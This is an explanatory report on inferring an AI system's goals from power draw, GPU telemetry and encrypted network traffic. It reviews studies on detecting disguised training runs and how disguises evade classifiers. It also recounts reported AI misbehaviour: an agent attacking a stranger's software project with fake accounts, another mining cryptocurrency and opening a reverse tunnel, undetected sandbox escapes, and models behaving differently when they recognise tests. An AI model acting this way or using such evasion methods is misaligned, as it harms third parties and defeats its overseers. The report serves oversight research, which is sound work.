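# Inferring an AI System's Goals from Its Physical and Computational Traces

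## What it means to infer a goal from traces

Inferring an AI system's goals from its traces means working out what the system is pursuing without relying on what it says about itself. The evidence is its footprint, which is everything it leaves for an outsider to measure, such as power use, hardware readings, network traffic, the resources it acquires and the changes it makes to its surroundings. The alternative is its self-report, which is anything the system says about its own aims, including the step-by-step reasoning that current language models write out before they act. People who monitor datacentres, analyse malicious software or study decision-making have each worked on part of this problem, but none of their methods covers every step from measuring something like power use to identifying a goal.

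### Three investigators

How much an observer can infer depends first on what they can see. An inspector outside a datacentre with a meter on the supply line, for example, can see the site's power draw over time but little else, and no files, messages or commands. With workload classifiers, which are programs that sort computations by their physical readings, she may be able to tell a long training run from a service answering customers' questions.

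A cloud provider, which owns the machines and rents them out, is better placed to infer a goal. It has telemetry (readings from hardware and software, such as power, temperature and memory use) and flow metadata (the addresses, times, sizes and durations of network connections). From these it can tell that a customer's machine sent 40 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at three in the morning, but not what the data contained.

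The incident responder arrives after something has gone wrong and has the full log of actions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was in this position in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left access to the real internet switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, according to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other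 AI coding assistants into helping. The investigators had every action and all of the model's written reasoning. Their best guess at the motive was that the model wanted to complete its task, but they called this "difficult to analyse".

Investigators who have the logs also have to read them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts for similar break-ins. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

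### Why the system's own account may not help

An inspector often has no account of a system's goals, because there is nobody to question and a customer with something to hide will not volunteer one. When a system does describe its aims, it can be wrong without any attempt to deceive, because acting on a preference and describing it seem to be separate skills. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained language models to choose according to randomly generated preferences, then tested whether they could report those preferences. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but scored below zero for the faithfulness of their reports. A 32-billion-parameter model did learn to report faithfully, but late. By one point in training, its faithfulness score had risen sharply to 0.83, while its score for the choices themselves had risen only slightly, to 0.92.

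Written reasoning can also omit what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers gave models hints and checked whether their reasoning acknowledged the hints' influence. One automated judge scored the reasoning as faithful 69.7% of the time and another 82.6%, so the estimated size of the problem depends on the judge.

Mythos 5 is a starker case. Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the moment before the attack and gradually added evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples when they added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK. Someone relying on the model's answers would have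 wrongly predicted that it would not attack.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it, that some are weakening faster than they expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing needs to put less of its reasoning in writing. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and UK AISI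 has no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

A model may also act differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's researchers read the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits, and in 43% of transcripts they linked a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reasonably objects that these numbers show neither the direction nor the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gives a rough estimate for one model, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell from 57%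 to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that merely telling an agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured, rightly or wrongly, did shift results. This may be compatible with the finding about peralice's line, which did say what the benchmark measured. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models also became test-aware, going from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months.

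Self-reports are still worth using, though all of this is reason to discount them. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rank written reasoning as the most informative signal available to people monitoring a model, and regard watching its actions alone as a floor. Järviniemi and colleagues could not verify the reasoning they read, but say they could not have understood the incident without it. Monitors can also miss actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes (sealed-off environments), with a monitor that read only actions, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs.

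### From trace to goal in four steps

An investigator working from the footprint starts with a trace, a single item such as a burst of outbound traffic. From it she identifies the activity, the kind of work the system is doing, such as training a model, running one, or mining cryptocurrency. She then works out the plan, which is how that activity fits with the system's other actions and what it is supposed to bring about. She needs the plan before she can infer a goal, which is the outcome the plan serves.

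Researchers at Alibaba had to do this while training a coding agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the company's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to probe the internal network. The team suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had issued the commands itself. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outbound connection that lets an outside computer get in past the firewall.

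It is about as certain as such things get that the agent did the mining, but its purpose is unclear. The task prompts had not asked for mining, and the tasks did not need it. The agent may have been raising money for something, or it may have been reproducing a script it had seen in training, with no use for the proceeds. *Let It Flow* calls the events "instrumental side effects", which does not settle the question, because an instrumental act serves some further end and a side effect serves none. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from the AI safety organisation LawZero, presents the same episode as a real case of an AI gone rogue and as evidence of drives that nobody designed. That is a claim about the agent's goal, which the firewall logs do not establish because they are evidence only of its activity.

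Confidence can fall quickly when each inference depends on the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst is 99% sure the agent was mining coins. If it was, the analyst gives a 50% chance that it meant to accumulate them, and if it did, a 20% chance that it wanted them for their own sake. The probability that all three are true is then about 10%.

That last condition matters because the same behavior can serve a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, or an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with something else. Money is useful for almost anything, so an agent that wants coins for their own sake and one that wants to buy more computing power could run the same mining program.

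### Which goal?

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean the goal somebody assigned, as when UK AISI told Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data. It can mean the goal that best predicts what the system does. In that incident, "get the data by any route that works" predicts the attack on a stranger better than "get the data within the exercise" does. Or it can mean a goal represented inside the system, some state of the network that stands for the outcome and steers behaviour towards it. According to LawZero, the assigned goal differs from the others because models first learn to imitate text by people who have goals of their own, and later training rewards them for acting coherently towards ends. The developers don't fully specify the resulting goals at either stage.

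The case for working with the predictive goal comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. This description is useful for guessing how bears will act as the climate changes, even if we don't know what goes on in the bear's head. An investigator who can't see inside a system is in much the same position, and a predictive goal has the advantage that further observations can count against it.

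Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that predictive measures of goal-directedness capture the fit between a model and a system and reveal no objective property of the system. They start from a definition on which a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its turns. Without the cheese, no route is better than any other, so a mouse wandering at random fits the hypothesis as well as a determined one. The turns also don't show whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

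They also criticize the idea that goals are represented inside a system, since a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, with no concept of cheese. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned did no better than chance. These were toy networks sorting synthetic data, so the result is weak evidence about a model like Mythos 5.

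To forecast a system's next move, an investigator needs a description of its goal that fits its behaviour, but two descriptions can fit equally well so far and predict different behaviour later. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. When Claude Opus 5 left an outside target alone, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, whereas Mythos 5 mostly reasoned that practical obstacles stood in the way. The two kinds of restraint could look identical on a power meter or in a traffic log, but restraint that depends on obstacles may last only as long as they do. Even knowing the correct goal would not let the investigator forecast everything the system does, because, as Bellot and colleagues prove, systems with the same goal and the same past behaviour can hold different beliefs about how the world works and so act differently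 in new conditions.

### States, rewards and odds

The mathematical version of the problem uses a few terms, most of which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A state is a situation the agent can be in. For example, a software agent that rents a processor by the hour might have two states, jobs waiting and no jobs waiting. An action is something the agent can do in a state, in this case keep the processor or release it. A policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, such as "keep while jobs are waiting, otherwise release".

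A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each situation or action. For example, a thrifty reward function might give 1 for releasing an idle processor and 0 for keeping it, while a hoarding one would do the reverse. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner that picks the action with the highest number releases the processor under the thrifty rewards, but so does a planner that picks the lowest number under the hoarding rewards. This is an example of non-identifiability, which means that behaviour alone cannot single out one goal. Inverse reinforcement learning methods, which infer a reward function from observed actions, therefore have to assume something about the planner.

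The usual assumption is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. The agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. With β = 2 and values of 1 and 0, a thrifty agent releases an idle processor about 88% of the time. With β = 0, it releases the processor half the time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human mistakes are systematic, and that an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake will bias any inference that treats its mistakes as noise.

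Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move the investigator between two hypotheses. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the investigator starts with odds of 100 to 1 against hoarding and then finds an idle processor still on the bill. A hoarder with the same β would keep it 88% of the time and a thrifty agent 12%, a ratio of about 7.4, so the odds against hoarding fall to roughly 13.5 to 1. After two more such nights, the odds favour hoarding by about 4 to 1.

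That calculation treats the three nights as independent, and they may well not be. If a bug in the release script leaves the processor running, it will do so every night, so the second and third nights add almost no evidence to the first. An idle processor on the bill is also more likely under the bug (nearly certain) than under hoarding (88%). An investigator who compared only thrift with hoarding would miss this better explanation.

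## Identifying the kind of computation from power and telemetry

An investigator has to know what a processor is computing before she can ask why. Most of the research on this comes from proposals to regulate AI and addresses the narrower question of whether a machine is training a model. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring chips to verify rules on large training runs. From October 2023 to January 2025 a United States executive order required developers to report any run that used more than 10^26 operations. A 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND described six layers of verification for an international agreement on AI, with proposals that include monitoring built into the chips, sensors outside them and interviews with staff. Researchers could already tell workloads apart when operators weren't hiding anything, and in 2026 several studies tested whether this is still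 possible when they are.

### Why training looks different from inference

A language model turns an input into an output through a series of calculations with stored numbers called weights. Running through the series once is called a forward pass. Inference, which means running a finished model, consists only of forward passes. Each training step also begins with a forward pass. A backward pass then calculates how each weight should change to reduce the model's error, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Finally, the optimizer update changes the weights.

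Each stage loads the GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) differently. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current flowing into a GPU and found that the clearest sign of training is the optimizer update, a stage that inference lacks. The current dips briefly during the update, probably because the GPU then spends more time moving numbers to and from memory than doing arithmetic.

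High power draw alone doesn't show that a system is training a model, because a busy service can draw as much power by processing more text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call energy a fundamental constraint on anyone hiding a training run, since training on a text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. But a power meter doesn't measure how much text is processed. Arithmetic done per byte of memory traffic doesn't reliably separate the two either. Of 286 non-training set-ups that Rahman and Tajdari ran on an H100, one of NVIDIA's datacentre GPUs, 101 fell within the range of training on this measure. A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

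During a large training run, power draw rises and falls in a cycle of about a second. Thousands of GPUs each process a share of the data, then pause to exchange results so that they all start the next step with the same weights. They draw more power while computing than while communicating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a model based on published measurements, in which computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle and power drops by roughly 30% during the exchange.

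Because the GPUs' power draw rises and falls in sync, their swings add up. The combined swing of N synchronised chips grows in proportion to N, while the random fluctuations of N independent chips grow only as the square root of N. For 10,000 chips, the synchronised swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, while the independent fluctuations are only 100 times as large. On a single A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, the training rhythm changed a power draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%.

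In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) saw fluctuations consistent with this account on real machines. They further trained (fine-tuned) the language model Llama-2 70B on 8 to 64 GPUs, and the fluctuations grew with the number of GPUs.

A service answering users has no shared rhythm of this kind, because requests arrive whenever people send them. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) describes two phases in each request. The GPU first reads the whole prompt, at 80–90% of its rated power, and then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at 40–60%. A busy server mixes both phases from many requests, and its power draw rises and falls with the number of requests in progress.

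The daily pattern of load is a weaker clue. In a simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, the load of a site serving users rose after nine in the morning and fell after ten at night. But a simulated site that ran only training and fine-tuning jobs also had a daily pattern, because people submit more of those jobs at some hours than at others.

### Three distances from the chip

The closest readings come from inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and traffic to the rest of the computer, and sampled them once a second. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included 867 of training (421 of them disguised), 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

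They then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, to recognise training from 30-second windows of readings. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. Whichever GPU model they left out of the training data, the classifier was more than 99% accurate on that model's undisguised runs. This depended on training it on a variety of chips. Classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than random guessing on datacentre GPUs.

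The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine, far below the scale of a frontier training run. The collection also lacks inference for many users at once, which is a serious gap because an inspector would need to distinguish a large commercial service from training.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured current from outside the chip. They clamped a probe around the supply cable of a single H200, a newer datacentre GPU, and sampled the current ten million times a second. The current is a side channel, a physical by-product of computation that reveals something about it. They collected 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on language models absent from its training data. Always guessing "training" would have scored 55%.

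The very high sampling rate mattered little. Almost all of the signal lay below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy was still about 95% with only one sample in 256. A more important limit is that the inference recordings only show a model reading prompts, so the 97% figure doesn't cover writing answers, which is the other half of what an AI service does.

An inspector may have access only to the power cable that supplies the building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this case. Their site allocates 90% of its peak power to one large job and the rest to eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. The task is to tell whether the large job is training or inference.

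The obvious method is to look for a spike at one frequency in the power signal. It fails because real training runs speed up and slow down as chips overheat or network links clog, which smears the spike out. So they borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency wanders. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and finds the path through the frames with the highest score:

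score = average over frames of (signal strength on the path − penalty × change in frequency since the last frame)

A training rhythm that drifts slowly still scores well because the path can follow it gradually, while random fluctuations score poorly because following them takes large jumps. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of windows without a large training run, the method detected every training run at moderate drift and 96% at the most extreme drift tested. The fixed-frequency test's detection rate fell from 98% with no drift to 23% at moderate drift.

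An ordinary meter can work, but it must sample at least twice a second and average over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, detection fell to 32%, because the highs and lows of a one-second cycle largely cancel out.

These results all come from synthetic data. Facility measurements are proprietary, so nobody outside the industry can check the simulated training load against them in detail. The simulated inference load has even weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues designed it themselves and have not compared it with measured traces. The 96% is therefore a prediction of the result on real meter data.

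### Who controls the sensor

The on-chip counters have the best evidence behind them but are the hardest to trust, because software on the monitored machine reads them, and whoever controls that software can report false values or replay old ones. This matters little when a cloud provider monitors a customer, since the provider runs the underlying system and the customer can't alter it. But if the provider itself is under suspicion, the counter readings are self-reported.

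Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this. Their results for a hardware owner assume a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed transmission of the readings, and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the tamper-resistant readers and verified monitoring firmware that such schemes need do not exist yet.

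A probe or meter that belongs to the inspector avoids the problem, because the operator can change its readings only by changing what the hardware does, which usually has some drawback for the operator. But the inspector needs access. A probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's has to sit on the chip's own supply cable, with protection against tampering and probably with inspectors on site. A facility meter is much easier to install, but the operator owns everything behind it, including the wiring and power equipment.

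A cheap sensor outside a computer can also be used to check one inside it. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug and compared the plug's power readings with the GPU's own during 49 workloads. The two agreed well for ordinary work, with wall power rising by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported. During some of the disguised runs, though, the rest of the computer drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts in ordinary AI and scientific work, and the GPU's counters did not register any of that activity.

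### What disguise does to the results

All three groups tried to disguise training as something else. Detection rates for the most effective disguise in each study were as follows.

| Study | Detection of the hardest disguise | Best result, and how they got it | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (on-chip counters) | 43% of windows | 100%, after training the classifier on examples of the disguise | Not measured |
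| Gargiulo and Kulp (current probe) | 48–88% of recordings | At least 98%, with an extra check for the optimizer update | 28–69% of training speed, across four disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated facility meter) | 27% of five-minute windows | 87% of runs, after watching for a day | 93% more computation for the same result |

Most disguises were much less effective than these. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguises, each against a classifier trained on the other 19, and average accuracy was 92.2%. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2% for this test, but that is the accuracy for the whole collection.) Accuracy was lowest, at 43%, against an evader who could study an earlier version of the classifier. However, the classifier also detected one disguise made without that advantage only 59% of the time.

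These results seem to depend most on whether the classifier was trained on the disguise being used. It catches familiar disguises nearly every time but may do little better than chance on new ones, and an inspector can't know which kind she is facing. The extra check in the second row looks slightly better than it is, because Gargiulo and Kulp set its threshold on the same recordings they used to count false alarms. When they used separate recordings, some false alarms appeared.

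Needing nearly twice the computation would be a heavy burden on a frontier training run, which is a tentative reason for optimism. But Kimpson and colleagues measured that increase on a model with 30 million parameters (weights), thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and they don't know whether it would be similar at full scale.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes a different approach that doesn't depend on anticipating how an operator might disguise a workload. The operator declares what a GPU will be doing, the inspector records what that work looks like, and a program then raises an alarm at anything that looks different. Kimpson tested this on 23.4 hours of supply-current readings from an H200. The program learned only from declared work, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. Run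 continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. These tests did not include the kind of disguise that worked best in the two earlier hardware studies, so comparing the results with those studies makes the new method look somewhat better than it is.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. In one test, Kimpson used recordings of an idle GPU to set the alarm threshold but left them out of the data that taught the program what declared work looks like. This raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also gave no false alarms, so from the outside it seemed to be working perfectly. An inspector can catch this mistake by occasionally running some training herself and checking that the alarm goes off.

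Kimpson also ran two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on the new recordings. The first, trained on disguised examples, detected all three runs in which training shared the GPU with inference, but labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. The second, trained only on undisguised work, mislabelled just 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed one of the three shared runs completely. Both studies used the same type of GPU, but the AI models had 168 million parameters in Kimpson's recordings and 4 to 21 billion in the originals, and the recording equipment was set up differently. A classifier's accuracy on one collection of recordings is evidently a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

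### How many alarms are real

Even a classifier that performs as reported can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flags 98.9% of the windows that contain training (its recall) and 3.06% of those that don't (its false-positive rate). Suppose that 1% of the windows at a site contain training. Out of 10,000 windows, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 that contain training and about 303 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 25% of the 402 alarms would be real.

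The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An alarm is 98.9 / 3.06, or about 32, times more probable if the window contains training. The odds of training were 1 to 99 before the alarm, so they are about 32 to 99 after it. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of alarms were correct, but most of their runs were training runs. An inspector who applied that 97% to a site where training is rare would greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm is correct.

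Watching for longer can help a lot if the errors in different windows are independent. Over a full day, the test for the simulated facility catches 87% of runs that use the strongest disguise, with a false-alarm rate set at 0.1%. If one site in a hundred is secretly training, the odds that a site which triggers an alarm is doing so are about 9 to 1. But if an honest customer's job resembles training, it will resemble it all day, just as the bug in the release script left the processor running every night. Kimpson and colleagues got 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, which is close to the intended rate, but they warn that false alarms at a real facility may be more strongly correlated.

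### Architecture and total compute

Telemetry can reveal which neural network design a GPU is training, as well as the broad type of work. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested this using one minute of data from each job on seven measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use. The 3,430 jobs covered 26 designs for images, language or graph data such as molecules. The best classifier identified the design correctly 93% of the time using a minute from the middle of the job. Using the first minute, the best result was about 83%, perhaps because loading data produces much the same readings whatever the network.

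The users were cooperative, and the classifier had already seen every design on a fixed list. An investigator facing an unknown system has no such list. Gargiulo and Kulp cite physical side-channel attacks by other researchers that went further, recovering network designs and even weights. Knowing the design can narrow down a system's possible goals a little. A network that generates images is unlikely to be trading shares, for example, though a general-purpose language model could be doing almost anything.

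Power also gives a rough idea of how many machines a job is using. Vercellino and colleagues found that average power rose in proportion to that number, so an inspector who knows the hardware can estimate it. Simply dividing the measured power by each machine's rated power can give too low a count, though. In their simulation of a 10-megawatt site running training and fine-tuning jobs, the draw peaked at about 7.3 megawatts even with every machine occupied.

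Estimating how much computation took place is much harder, as Kimpson and colleagues show in their study of covert compute. They start from a simple relation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The energy an A100 used per operation varied from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. Most of that variation came from the number format, since more precise arithmetic takes more energy, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy used by a factor of almost two. Even after subtracting the overhead, an inspector therefore can't tell from a meter reading alone whether the chip performed a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

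They express the resulting uncertainty as β, the largest amount of undeclared computation that the power readings can't rule out, divided by the amount the machine could do in the same time in its declared number format. β is at most 1.16, and it can exceed 1 because the chip runs some coarser formats faster than the declared one. The 1.16 bound assumes that every uncertain quantity takes its least favourable value at once, but they also constructed a case that hides undeclared computation equal to 0.41 on the same scale. With the most extensive extra checks, including re-running the declared work, β falls to 0.059.

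On a cluster capable of 10^26 operations in the period, even a fraction of 0.059 leaves room for about 6 × 10^24 undeclared operations. The measurements come from individual GPUs, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude. They suggest that power measurements alone can't enforce a limit like the one in the American executive order, although such measurements could help detect that a large run is under way.

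### From activity to purpose

The facility meter can correctly detect a periodic schedule but misidentify the activity, because training is only one source of such schedules. Kimpson and colleagues list other possible triggers, including repetitive non-AI programs and large batches of synchronized inference. The power-management system of their A100 also produced a slow oscillation of its own, at about one cycle every two or three seconds. Kimpson's monitor doesn't identify the activity either, because its alarm indicates only that the work was undeclared. It sounded almost continuously during undeclared non-AI work, and it flagged a run that performed the training computations but discarded every update, so the model learned nothing.

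Even if the inspector establishes that a site is training a language model, she still doesn't know what data the model is learning from or what behaviour the training rewards. The counters reveal nothing about content. Rahman and Tajdari consider this a strength of their method, since customers will more readily accept monitoring that protects their secrets, but it is the main limitation for an investigator interested in goals. Their scheme would classify the cryptocurrency mining by Alibaba's agent ROME as "other", along with video rendering.

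Inference, which an AI system runs whenever it acts in the world, is even harder to interpret. Vercellino and colleagues sent coding and conversational requests to the language model Llama-3 70B. The power traces for the two looked much alike and depended mainly on how many requests arrived per second. Power measurements that barely distinguish coding from conversation are unlikely to distinguish an agent repairing a company's software from one breaking into it.

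## Reading network traffic

Network traffic can reveal more about an AI system's purpose than power readings can. For example, an agent that repairs a company's software will probably connect to different machines than one that breaks into it. Investigators can rarely read the messages themselves, because they are usually encrypted. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi et al., 2025), a review of programs that classify encrypted traffic, cites a Google figure that more than 93% of pages loaded in Chrome used encryption as of October 2024.

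### What encryption leaves visible

Most internet encryption uses a protocol called TLS. It hides what a message contains, but routers still need an address to deliver it to, so the addresses of both machines stay readable. Data travels in packets, which are chunks of up to about 1,500 bytes, and an observer can also record each packet's size, direction and time of arrival. The sizes are informative because TLS barely changes them:

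size of encrypted data = size of original data + a small constant

With the current version, TLS 1.3, length is the only thing anyone can learn from the encrypted content itself, according to Wickramasinghe and colleagues.

An observer can often see the website's name too, because the connecting machine usually sends it unencrypted in its opening message. *ProtoTab* (2026) describes two newer measures that hide the name. Encrypted Client Hello encrypts it in that opening message, and encrypted DNS hides the lookup that converts the name into an address. The observer then has only the address, which may belong to a hosting company with many customers. In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) crawled a public registry of services that AI agents can connect to. Requests to 75% of the 1,424 services listed went first to one of three companies: Cloudflare, Amazon or Google.

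### From packets to a label

A 40-gigabyte upload takes about 27 million packets, too many to read one by one. Monitoring software therefore groups packets into flows. All packets in a flow share the same source address, destination address, protocol and pair of ports (numbers that separate the different connections on one machine). The flows in both directions together make a session. The software can then record the whole upload in one line, for example that machine A sent machine B 40 gigabytes from 03:00 to 03:06 and received less than one gigabyte of acknowledgements.

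The software then computes features, which are numbers that summarise the session, such as the average packet size, the gaps between packets or the ratio of data sent to data received. Finally, a rule or a trained classifier turns the features into a label, such as "backup" or "video call".

An analyst can detect some activities with a simple rule. To find periodic check-ins, the analyst takes the gaps between successive connections to the same address and divides their standard deviation by their mean. A program that connects every 300 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, scores 0.02, while connections at random times score about 1. Malware contacting its controller will often score low, but so will a program checking for updates, because the rule detects only regular timing.

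An analyst can spot a bulk outbound transfer by its volume and its ratio of data sent to data received, since browsing is mostly downloading. To detect scanning, the analyst counts how many different addresses or ports one machine tries in a short time and how many answer. A machine that sends one small packet to each of 254 neighbouring addresses and gets nine replies is almost certainly scanning, as ROME may have been when it set off Alibaba's firewall. A security team checking its own network for weaknesses would produce the same counts.

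### Conversations with language models

Chatbots usually send their answers one token at a time, so the user can start reading before the answer is complete. If each token is sent separately, the size of the encrypted data reveals the token's length. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used these lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

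In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to recognise one topic without reconstructing any text. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version to 28 language models 100 times. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They recorded the sizes of the encrypted chunks in each answer and the time between chunks, then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering conversations. They used 20 of the 100 versions only for testing.

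Each classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of alarms that are correct) across all levels of recall (the share of targets found). The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text has 98% instead of 97%, but its table shows only 12 models above 98%. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model. Chunk sizes alone were usually enough to detect the targets.

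McDonald and Bar Or also estimate how the classifier would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, they project 100% precision when it finds a fifth of the target conversations. This estimate is fragile, since for four of these models projected precision drops to 10.5% when the classifier has to find half of the targets. One false alarm among roughly 2,300 background conversations would produce that figure, so "100%" seems to mean that a test of about that size happened to contain no false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading. The Quora questions covered many subjects, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise answers to short legal questions, and nobody tested whether it also flags conversations about tax evasion.

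In a larger study, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested what else an eavesdropper could learn from the same kind of data. They sent 60 prompts to 10 small open models 100 times each. Their classifier, which saw packet sizes, directions and times but no addresses, identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. It was almost as accurate without the full set of 168 features, using only measurements of bursts, which are runs of consecutive packets travelling in the same direction.

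Identifying the kind of request was harder. The prompts fell into six categories, including summaries, code, mathematics and adversarial requests, and the classifier chose the right one 67.4% of the time from the responses alone, compared with 16.7% for guessing. It most often confused code with mathematics, probably because the answers to both tend to proceed in similar steps. The drop from 97.7% for identifying the model matters to an investigator, because knowing which model was used is much less useful than knowing what somebody asked it to do.

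### Agents at work

An agent's traffic has more structure than chat traffic because the agent also calls tools. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe the patterns this creates between a user and an agent in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. When the agent generates an image, a short text description comes first, then a pause, then a large burst of data. Writing code and running it remotely produces a long exchange with many steps. Their classifier, AgentPrint, sorted traffic into five such behaviours with 94.1% accuracy. It also told 50 agents apart with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.866. When the test included agents missing from the training data, the median score for the 50 known agents stayed above 0.80.

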